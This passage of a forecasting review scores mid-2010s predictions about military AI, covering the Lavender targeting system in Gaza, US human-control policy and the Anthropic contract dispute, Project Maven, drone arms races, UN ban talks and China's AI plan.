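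6. Officers compared the expected civilian deaths with a limit, which was 15 or 20 for a junior militant at times, and chose a bomb. For junior militants it was usually an unguided one.

The reported error rate comes from a check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war. Analysts found that Lavender had classified 90 percent of them correctly, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. The list had 37,000 people at its peak. If the same 10 percent error rate applied to all of them, 3,700 were marked by mistake.

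The true number was probably higher. Whenever officers lowered the threshold, they added people who looked less like known militants, so the error rate should have risen. The check also tested only whether a person was affiliated with Hamas. One source said the training data included civil defence workers, and analysts may have counted some people like them as correct. Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members, 7,000 fewer than the number of people on the list. Members of Islamic Jihad may account for the gap, but so could a low threshold.

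The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Either the officers remembered the dates imprecisely, or the most automated phase was short.

### What Israel denies

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the *Guardian* that it has no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must examine each target independently and commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike.

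The first part of the denial is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. A later NZ Herald article also describes Lavender as giving Palestinians a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. It adds that some Israeli officers worried because reports to senior leaders did not show how intelligence was derived.

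According to Human Rights Watch, the tool is trained on data about people the army already suspects of links to a militant group, then searches a larger, unlabelled dataset for similar people. Its training data includes no confirmed civilians. This makes its mistakes hard to measure, because an apparent false alarm might be an undiscovered militant.

In the second part of its denial, the army says what analysts must do, whereas the officers described what they did, so both may be telling the truth. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis, similarly found the two accounts "at least partially consonant". Human Rights Watch confirmed the kind of software involved, but could not document when or where the army used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The evidence for the 20-second check still comes from anonymous officers.

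### A decision in form and in substance

Even if everything the officers said is true, a person approved every strike. Human Rights Watch, which has long campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, says that these tools are not autonomous weapons for this reason. A prediction that the Israeli army would keep a human in the loop would have been formally correct.

But the check the officers described could catch a mistake only if Lavender had marked a woman. The reviewer would then cancel the strike, because the army assumed that neither group had women in its military wing. The reviewer had no way to tell if Lavender had marked the wrong man, such as a son, brother or other man to whom a militant had given his phone. One senior officer said most errors arose this way.

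A person makes a real decision only if they have enough time and information to notice a wrong target and are free to reject it. One person spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, but at an hour per name the review would take more than 18 years. An army that wants to attack tens of thousands of people within weeks therefore has to hire a great many analysts or give up careful review.

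People chose to treat junior militants as targets, to bomb them at home and to accept a given number of civilian deaths, so it would also be wrong to say that the machine decided. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. These decisions mattered far more than the 20-second reviews, but each covered hundreds or thousands of people. Careful work on individual cases used to limit how many people the army could consider killing, and the software removed that limit.

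One of the officers defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said the machine "did it coldly". Algorithms do not feel rage, which is a fair argument for using them to judge who is a militant. It is a less persuasive argument for the whole process, because other officers described a vindictive mood among the people who set the limits on civilian deaths.

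Paul Scharre had seen this problem in February 2016, when he said that "having a person in the loop is not enough," as quoted in Slashdot's *New Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*. He wanted the human to be actively engaged, not "just a cog". Two months later, CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) urged diplomats to think about the human's role in an attack, because rules based on the technology of the time would soon be out of date. Both were recommendations, so they cannot be scored, but they would have been more useful to someone preparing for Gaza than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

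### Did authoritarian states automate first?

Russia is the best evidence for Work's prediction about authoritarian states. Its self-targeting V2U drones appeared within ten years of his speech, but most Russian drones still had pilots, so Russia was far from total automation.

There is little evidence about China because it has not fought a war in these years. Zeng Yi, the arms executive, expected to sell autonomous weapons, but sales talk does not show what Chinese commanders would permit.

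Democracies have moved in the same direction. Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea. Israel's elected government oversaw the most extensive known use of software to propose people as targets. The United States developed the LRASM, an anti-ship missile that can fly hundreds of miles without contact, then identify and attack a ship by itself. A human picks the target before launch, so the LRASM fits Work's rule, but nobody can check the missile's identification before it strikes.

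Work argued that automation appeals to dictators because it concentrates power in a few hands. The same reasoning could support the opposite conclusion, since a dictator who fears losing control has good reason to want a trusted officer rather than a program to make the final decision.

Kendall's explanation fits the evidence better. He expected armies that worried less about civilians to give up human control for speed, and he did not limit this prediction to dictatorships. The Israeli officers described roughly this trade, with quick approval replacing careful approval. The argument is slightly circular, though, because outsiders judge how much an army cares about civilians partly by how it chooses its targets. Jamming also pushed both Russia and Ukraine towards autonomy, whatever their leaders thought of human judgement.

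### American policy from 2012 to 2026

The Pentagon never had a rule that a human must approve every attack. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", although Kendall said in 2016 that the policy required "meaningful human control". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. The 2012 version allowed autonomous weapons if senior officials approved them before development and again before use. It exempted from this review supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles. The January 2023 revision kept the phrase about human judgment and added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered another update.

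So Work's promise was stricter than the written policy, and a later administration could drop it without changing the directive. The first major public test was a contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human involvement, and lost a $200 million contract.

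In March 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November Morse (2026) thought the court would probably do so, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

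Kendall had worried that restraint would put American forces at a disadvantage. Ten years later, the Pentagon's lawyers made a very similar argument against a supplier. The Washington judges accepted it, writing that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not let a company prohibit it by contract from letting a machine decide to kill, but not that the Pentagon has let a machine do so. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, which is a narrower position than holding that only humans may kill. Work had also limited his refusal to "at this time". The case is not a good test of Carter's prediction either, because it was a company that insisted on human involvement, and it is unclear what the public wanted.

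Since then the Pentagon has started to reorganise itself around autonomy. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the plan (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command would probably both supervise autonomous weapons more closely and buy more of them.

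Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed human control in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, whereas in November 2024 the American and Chinese governments had both put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also a very low standard, since it would cover an officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male.

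### Project Maven and the choice of targets

Public warnings about military AI in the mid-2010s mostly concerned weapons that would hunt people by themselves. When the Lavender story appeared, Fortune (2024) noted that coverage had focused on "Terminator-style autonomous weapons". Armies were using AI on a large scale to find and propose targets before weapons that selected their own targets became common.

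Robert Work came closest to predicting this. In December 2015 he listed five building blocks, the first of which was learning machines that would sift intelligence and show analysts what deserved a closer look. The following March he said the military was already using such machines to study how the Islamic State was organised.

In April 2017 Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, signed the memo that created Project Maven. American drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so Maven's engineers trained software to mark 38 kinds of object, such as vehicles and people, for an analyst to check. The military began using it in the Middle East that December. By February 2024 the software was helping to choose targets. Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said it had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and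 that people checked its results at every step.

Work deserves only partial credit for foresight, because he had the authority to make his prediction come true. He was also much too optimistic about what the machines would achieve. In 2016 he said they would let the United States "get after ISIS as a network" and inflict a lasting defeat. The Islamic State lost its last territory in 2019, but its network kept organising attacks.

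The most accurate warning about human review came from Maven's critics. In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the project, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, supported them with an open letter warning that once commanders came to see recognition software as reliable, they would be tempted to weaken or remove human review. The Israeli officers described something very close to this. The army reportedly stopped requiring real checks after a sample showed that Lavender was right 90 percent of the time.

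### The scores

Work's promise about lethal authority counts as a prediction because he left office in July 2017, and his successors had to decide whether to keep it until March 2026. It was also partly a statement of policy, which would normally count as a goal. It scores 1 for form because there is no known case before March 2026 of American forces letting a weapon select and kill people outside the exceptions he allowed. Secrecy makes this weaker evidence than it would be for a civilian technology. The promise has no score for substance because nobody outside the military knows how long American reviewers spend on each target or how often they reject one.

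Kendall's prediction that adversaries would go further gets full marks because of Russia's drones. His warning about a disadvantage remains untested, since American forces have not fought an opponent that relies on such weapons. Work's belief that teams of people and machines would win cannot be scored for the same reason. The critics' letter loses a little credit because it concerned software that recognises objects in video, while Lavender uses personal data.

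Carter's remark has no date in the record, but he left office in January 2017, so the ten-year rule gives a deadline of January 2027 at the latest.

| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, March 2016 | The US will not let machines decide to kill, except when events are too fast for people | March 2026 | In form 1; in substance cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | Target repeating |
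| Work, December 2015 | Authoritarian states will move towards fully automated weapons (adoption) | December 2025 | 0.25 | Historical analogy |
| Work, December 2015 | American teams of people and machines will beat the automated forces of authoritarian states (effect) | December 2025 | Cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | Historical analogy |
| Work, December 2015 | The US military will use learning machines to sift intelligence and direct analysts (adoption) | December 2025 | 1 | Target repeating |
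| Work, March 2016 | Learning machines will help the US to defeat the Islamic State's network for good (effect) | March 2026 | 0 | None given |
| Kendall, August 2016 | Adversaries will use weapons that attack without human approval (readiness) | August 2026 | 1 | Incentive reasoning |
| Kendall, August 2016 | Human control will put the US at a fundamental disadvantage (effect) | August 2026 | Cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | Incentive reasoning |
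| Carter, by January 2017 | The American public will insist on human involvement when the military uses force | January 2027 at the latest | Cannot be scored (no usable evidence) | None given |
| International Committee for Robot Arms Control, May 2018 | Commanders who come to trust recognition software will weaken human review (effect) | May 2028 | 0.75 | Incentive reasoning |

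## Forecasts of an arms race, of spread to terrorists and of a ban

The academics who criticised Project Maven worried about what would happen inside one army, but the signatories of the 2015 open letter also predicted how rival armies and terrorists would behave. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable", and that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". It would then "only be a matter of time" before the weapons reached the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) published the letter's full text.

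The signatories based this forecast on a contrast with nuclear weapons, which need expensive materials that are hard to get. Because autonomous weapons need no such materials, the signatories expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply, and they used the Kalashnikov to illustrate the point.

### The warnings of 2017 and 2018

The Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* followed in August 2017. According to IEEE Spectrum, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed it. They included Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. IBTimes UK's *AI pioneers like Elon Musk tell UN to ban killer robots* quotes their prediction that autonomous weapons, once developed, would permit war on a larger scale than ever and at "timescales faster than humans can comprehend". The founders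 also feared that hackers would take control of the weapons, and that despots and terrorists would use them on innocent people.

The press release called for a ban, but the letter was more cautious, as Fortune (2017) noted. A scorer should use the letter, since that is what the founders signed.

Three months later the Future of Life Institute and Stuart Russell, an AI professor at Berkeley who had signed the 2015 letter, released *Slaughterbots*. In this eight-minute film, swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill political opponents. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva that month, and more than two million people watched it online.

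Paul Scharre objected that the plot needed several unlikely things to happen together. Governments would have to mass-produce such drones to kill civilians and then lose control of them to terrorists, while nobody had a working defence. In reply, Russell and his colleagues doubted that good defences existed and said that arms makers would sell to many buyers.

Twenty-six researchers from universities, think tanks and the AI company OpenAI published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2018. They looked about five years ahead and covered hacking, propaganda and physical attacks. They wrote only that AI "may" expand the threat from drones.

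The two most quoted lines of the period were broader. In September 2017 Putin told schoolchildren that drones would fight future wars and that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added, though headlines mostly left this out, that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Three days later Musk tweeted that national competition for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo".

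### Conditions, missing deadlines and warnings

The arms-race forecast is conditional, so a scorer has to check first whether a major power pushed ahead and then whether an arms race followed. If none had pushed ahead, the forecast would get no score. In formal logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, but scoring forecasts that way would let a forecaster build a perfect record from conditions that never happen.

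Musk's tweet fails at this step. He was comparing possible causes of a war that has not happened, so there is no outcome to check his answer against. The absence of that war does not prove him wrong either, because he did not predict it.

The letter's condition was met almost at once. The Pentagon was already planning the Third Offset in 2015 and asked Congress to fund it in 2016. The forecast therefore becomes an unconditional prediction that a global arms race would follow. It is harder to show that one country's push caused the race, because the main cause in Ukraine was Russia's invasion.

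"Only a matter of time" gives no deadline, so the ten-year rule sets one of July 2025. A score of 0 would mean only that terrorists did not have the weapons by then, and they might still get them later.

The letter was also a warning, and a scorer should grade a warning only if no action averted the danger. Governments held talks, and some endorsed voluntary principles, but neither stopped an army that wanted the weapons, so the letter still gets a score.

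A warning can make the outcome it predicts more likely. If famous scientists call an arms race nearly inevitable, a defence ministry may conclude that it should start early. It is hard to tell how often this happened, since ministries had many other reasons to start early.

### Who has armed drones

Armed drones have spread widely beyond regular armies. Islamic State fighters used small ones around Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In 2018 attackers flew two drones carrying explosives towards President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela as he gave a speech in Caracas, but he was not hurt. Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Houthis in Yemen and militias in Iraq have used larger drones, many of Iranian design. In January 2024 a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan.

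Mexican drug cartels have used drones against soldiers, police and each other. Guerrilla groups in Colombia have done the same, and a drone attack there in August 2025 brought down a police helicopter and killed at least 12 officers. Rebels in Myanmar and jihadists in the Sahel also have armed drones.

In nearly all these cases a person flew the drone to its target or chose the target before launch. There seems to be no well-documented case of a terrorist group, cartel or militia using a weapon that selects its own targets. Even the disputed 2020 incident in Libya involved forces of the UN-recognised government, with weapons from Turkey.

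No one has carried out the kind of killing shown in *Slaughterbots*, in which software picks many individuals out of a population. Drones have killed large numbers of civilians. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, cites a Sudanese official who said that one drone attack had killed more than 150 people, and a UN report that at least 19 people, ten of them children, were killed in a single weekend. But Deen does not indicate that software chose the victims.

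Sudan is also where the letter's warning about ethnic cleansing is most relevant. In January 2025 the American government concluded that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, had committed genocide in Darfur. The group had drones, but survivors mostly described gunmen who picked out victims by ethnicity, and the group had plenty of men willing to do this.

This suggests why the forecast about terrorists has failed so far. Most armed groups want to hit a few known targets, and a person flying a drone remotely can do that. The letter's signatories assumed that groups would take up autonomous weapons once they could get them, without accounting for whether they would need them. Groups could still adopt these weapons if police and armies jam more of their drones. Jamming pushed Russia and Ukraine towards autonomy, and targeting modules are now fairly cheap.

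The black market also mattered less than the signatories expected. Many groups simply bought civilian drones that were legally on sale.

### Whether there is an arms race

Political scientists usually reserve "arms race" for rivals that build up their weapons unusually fast and in response to each other. Russia and Ukraine clearly fit this definition. Each side has copied the other's drones and jammers within months, and both have increased production enormously. Most of those drones still have remote pilots, but the competition has also led to the V2U and Ukraine's tests in Crimea.

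The case is weaker for the United States and China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Officials said it was a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops, so the rivalry was real. But the programme reportedly delivered only hundreds by its deadline, which is slow for an arms race.

In June 2025 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 percent of its total request of roughly $960 billion. It was the first time the Pentagon had given these systems their own budget line. Their share could grow quickly, and spending may understate the effort because much of the software is cheap compared with ships and aircraft.

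China publishes no comparable figure. In 2021, researchers at Georgetown University used a sample of public contracts to estimate that its military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The sample would have missed secret contracts. China's stated policy is also ambiguous. In April 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. They defined these as weapons that nobody can switch off and that learn to exceed their instructions, so the ban would cover only weapons that few armies would want.

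Russia says more about the law than about its budget. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russian diplomats argue that existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons and that any talks must take account of states' defence interests.

Scharre argued in 2021 that "AI arms race" was the wrong term, because AI is a general technology, more like electricity than a missile, and military spending on it was too small to qualify. He thought the greater danger was that fear of falling behind would lead armies to skip safety tests. His objection to the term is a good one for AI in general, but it is weaker for drones that choose their own targets, because armies can count, copy and counter those like any other weapon.

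Official language has become more alarmed. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that in November 2025 most countries at the UN voted for a text about "the risk of an emerging arms race". By August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) were saying that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Both hoped that the November conference in Geneva would open the way to binding rules, so they had reason to stress urgency. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) uses the term "arms race" outright, but applies it to new military technology in general.

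American plans have grown since the letter's deadline. Hegseth promised that the Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", Weeks (2026) reported in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, written for an antiwar website. Each armed service will also set up its own branch of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

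The command does not exist yet. It needs legislation and has a target date of 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth justified it mainly by the lessons of Ukraine, so it responds to a new way of fighting as much as to a particular rival. He also announced Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Elon Musk, who signed both the 2015 and 2017 letters, is one of the study's three co-directors.

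### The attempt at a ban

The 2015 signatories pointed to earlier treaties as a reason for hope. Chemists and biologists had supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and physicists had supported the ban on blinding lasers. States agreed to the laser ban in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely, under the same convention that now covers the talks on autonomous weapons. But armies have much more to lose from a ban on autonomous weapons, because a drone that can finish its attack after jammers have cut its link is very useful, while blinding lasers were not.

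The convention also works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. In November 2023 members agreed only to spend up to 20 days over the next two years drafting "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). This meant they would discuss what the rules might contain before deciding whether the rules would be binding.

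UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave the clearest date for a treaty. According to Stop Killer Robots, he and the ICRC's president called for new international law in October 2023, and he urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. The campaign's supporters also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Countries vote first in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, and then in the full Assembly.

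| Year | In favour, First Committee | In favour, full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 164 |

Only three countries voted against the 2024 resolution in the full General Assembly, and 15 abstained (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The next year's resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025), passed with six votes against and seven abstentions. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

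Support was high from the start and has barely changed. Small differences between the columns mean little because some delegations miss one of the votes. In 2024, for example, five countries voted for the resolution in the full Assembly but not in committee, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

The votes are also a poor guide to the chances of a treaty, because Assembly resolutions are not binding and these mostly called for more talks. In November 2026 campaigners counted only 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, according to Jurist.

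In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that Russia blocked the opening session over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates never formally adopted an agenda and spent the whole week in informal talks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that they reached a deal at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

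The deal gives government experts until 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument, though treaty supporters had wanted "negotiate". According to Rauf, Russia also insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". Members will decide later whether the instrument will be binding.

Like Russia, the United States was an obstacle to binding rules, proposing five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Because Russia objected, some of these governments probably didn't have to block a treaty themselves. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted rules, softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

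The Swiss chair called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate. The ICRC's view is more persuasive because, after 13 years of discussion, members have still not agreed that the rules should be binding, and any of them can block the text in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did in the Oslo Process, which banned cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto and might make companies and allied armies more reluctant to supply or use the weapons. However, the United States, Russia and China never joined the 2008 treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025 because it feared a Russian attack.

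### The scores

The arms-race forecast gets 0.5. Russia and Ukraine were in a race by July 2025, but the signatories predicted a global one, and there was still little evidence that the other major powers were racing. A scorer who counted any competitive military programme as a race would give full marks.

The Kalashnikov forecast gets 0.25, because autonomous weapons were cheap enough for Russia to launch dozens a day but few armies had them. The ten-year rule is a strict test for this comparison, since the Soviet army adopted the Kalashnikov in 1949 and the rifle became common among guerrillas mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. The piloted FPV drone has come much closer to being the Kalashnikov of the 2020s, but the letter excluded drones whose targets people choose.

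Guterres called for a treaty in 2023, after the mid-2010s, and his call was an appeal rather than a forecast. If read as a forecast, it would almost certainly prove false on 31 December 2026.

| Forecaster and date | Claim as reworded | Deadline | Score | Way of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July 2015 | If a major power pushes ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race will follow (effect) | July 2025 | 0.5 | Incentive reasoning |
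| Open letter, July 2015 | Autonomous weapons will be cheap, and all significant military powers will have them in large numbers (adoption) | July 2025 | 0.25 | Bottleneck reasoning |
| Open letter, July 2015 | Autonomous weapons will reach the black market and terrorists (adoption) | July 2025 | 0 | Bottleneck reasoning |
| Company founders, August 2017 | Autonomous weapons will permit war on a larger scale than ever and too fast for people to follow (effect) | August 2027 | Not yet due | None given |
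| *Slaughterbots*, November 2017, read as a forecast | Attackers will use small drones with facial recognition to kill large numbers of chosen people (effect) | November 2027 | Not yet due | Cost-trend reasoning |
| *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, February 2018 | AI may expand the threat from drone attacks | February 2023 | Cannot be scored (too vague) | Cost-trend reasoning |
| Putin, September 2017 | The country that leads in AI will rule the world (effect) | September 2027 | Not yet due | None given |
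| Musk, September 2017 | If there is a third world war, competition over AI will be its likeliest cause | None | Cannot be scored (condition not met) | Incentive reasoning |
| Guterres, October 2023 | States ought to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 | December 2026 | Cannot be scored (exhortation) | Target repeating |

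## Forecasts that China would lead in AI by a given date

At a CNAS conference in November 2017, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, summarised the Chinese government's new AI plan. He said that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. People have quoted these dates as his own forecast ever since.

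### What Schmidt said

In the transcript of Schmidt (2017), *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, Schmidt introduced the dates by saying that he had read China's strategy, and right after giving them he added that the Chinese "government said that". He wanted to persuade his audience that the United States needed a strategy too.

Later, an audience member asked how likely the United States was to still be dominant in five years. Schmidt gave no probability. He assumed that "our lead will continue over the next five years" but that China would catch up very fast, and that the two would "possibly" be at the same level by the end of that period. He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States in that time.

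Schmidt was misquoted while he was still on stage. A State Department official told him, "you said China will be ahead of us by 2020", which was neither his own view nor his summary of the plan. Schmidt answered the question without correcting the claim. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, then presented the second date as his own forecast. Military.com's *Google Exec* included his remark that the dates came from the Chinese government, but opened by saying that China would overtake the United States if Americans did not change their mindset. That is a conditional warning, which a scorer would have to leave out because the United States did act, notably by restricting exports of advanced chips from 2022.

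Defense One also quoted Schmidt's own view slightly differently from the CNAS transcript. In Defense One's version, the American lead would last five years "and then" China would catch up, whereas in the transcript China catches up during the five years. CNAS edited the transcript for clarity, so only the recording could show what he said. In both versions, the United States stays ahead until about November 2022.

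Schmidt's own estimate contradicted the 2020 date, and taking a rival's goal seriously is not the same as predicting that the rival will meet it on time. The headline writers' mistake was partly understandable, because Schmidt used the dates to alarm people, told them they would be crazy to treat the Chinese as second-class, and admitted that he was concerned.

### What the Chinese government planned

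China's cabinet, the State Council, released the plan on 20 July 2017. Creemers, Webster and colleagues published an English version, *Full Translation* (2017), less than two weeks later. The plan sets goals for technology and for the value of what the planners called the core AI industry and related industries.

| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
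| 2025 | "Some technologies and applications" world-leading | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading, with China the main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Schmidt's summary was bolder than the plan. The plan said that by 2025 China would lead in some technologies and applications, not that it would be better than the United States. It also said that China already led the world in speech and image recognition, so by its own account China had met the 2025 goal eight years early. The goal for 2020 is vague, because a country could be "in step" by being level with the leader or by belonging to the leading group. Schmidt replaced these goals, which were almost impossible to miss, with definite claims, and headline writers then presented the claims as his forecast.

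The financial goals are easier to check. Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026) reports that the minister of industry, Li Lecheng, said in March 2026 that the core AI industry was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025. That is three times the 2025 goal and already above the 2030 goal. A ministry official repeated the figure in October and described it as an estimate, according to Chen's *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架* (2026). Shen's *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元* (2026) reports that the ministry expected more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 alone.

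It is unclear whether the ministry counts the same things as the planners did in 2017. The plan's goals do not define the core industry. Li used the term for the 1.2 trillion yuan, but Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports that a research institute under his ministry gave the same total for the whole "AI industry". The institute put 55 percent of the industry chain in applications, some of which might have counted as related industries in 2017. Local figures are also suspiciously large. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) gives the city an AI industry of more than 550 billion yuan. Either almost half of the national industry is in Shanghai, or the city uses a broader definition than the ministry.

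China exceeded its 2025 goal by enough that these doubts don't change the result. Excluding applications leaves 45 percent of the 1.2 trillion yuan, or 540 billion, which is still more than the goal of 400 billion. But 540 billion is well short of the trillion yuan planned for 2030, so whether China has already met that goal depends on whether applications count.

No clear official figure exists for 2020 on the same basis. The institute reported 40 percent growth in 2025. If the industry had grown that fast for five years, it would have been worth about 223 billion yuan in 2020 (1.2 trillion divided by 1.4 five times), and slower growth would imply a higher 2020 figure. So China probably passed 150 billion yuan, but an estimate worked out backwards from later growth is too weak to score.

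None of these goals includes a figure for the United States. China could meet them all and still have weaker AI than the United States, so meeting them would not show that China leads.

### Who had the best model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Most people who say a country leads in AI probably mean that it makes the best frontier model, though in 2017 few people expected a single kind of model to matter so much.

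China had not caught up with the United States in general-purpose AI by the end of 2020, though Chinese companies were already very good at facial recognition. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Chinese laboratories did not announce models of that size until the spring of 2021. Size is, however, a crude measure of a model's ability.

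OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the month Schmidt's five-year forecast ended. Baidu, China's main search company, presented its rival chatbot the following March. The American lead at the time was more than a year, judging by *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025), a report from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. So Schmidt was right about which country would lead, even though he named Google, Facebook and Baidu as the three leading companies and did not mention OpenAI.

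The research group Epoch AI tracks AI capability with an index that combines many tests, and has found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on this index, while the best Chinese models, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, all scored about 145. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. China was therefore not "better than us" by the end of 2025.

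A year later, American models are further ahead on at least one prominent ranking. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46. According to Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, by early December Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47. All of the top ten were American.

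Users see a much smaller difference. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in late November with 1527 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 22nd with 1488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The points work like chess ratings, so if two models are d points apart, the stronger should win this share of the votes:

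share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

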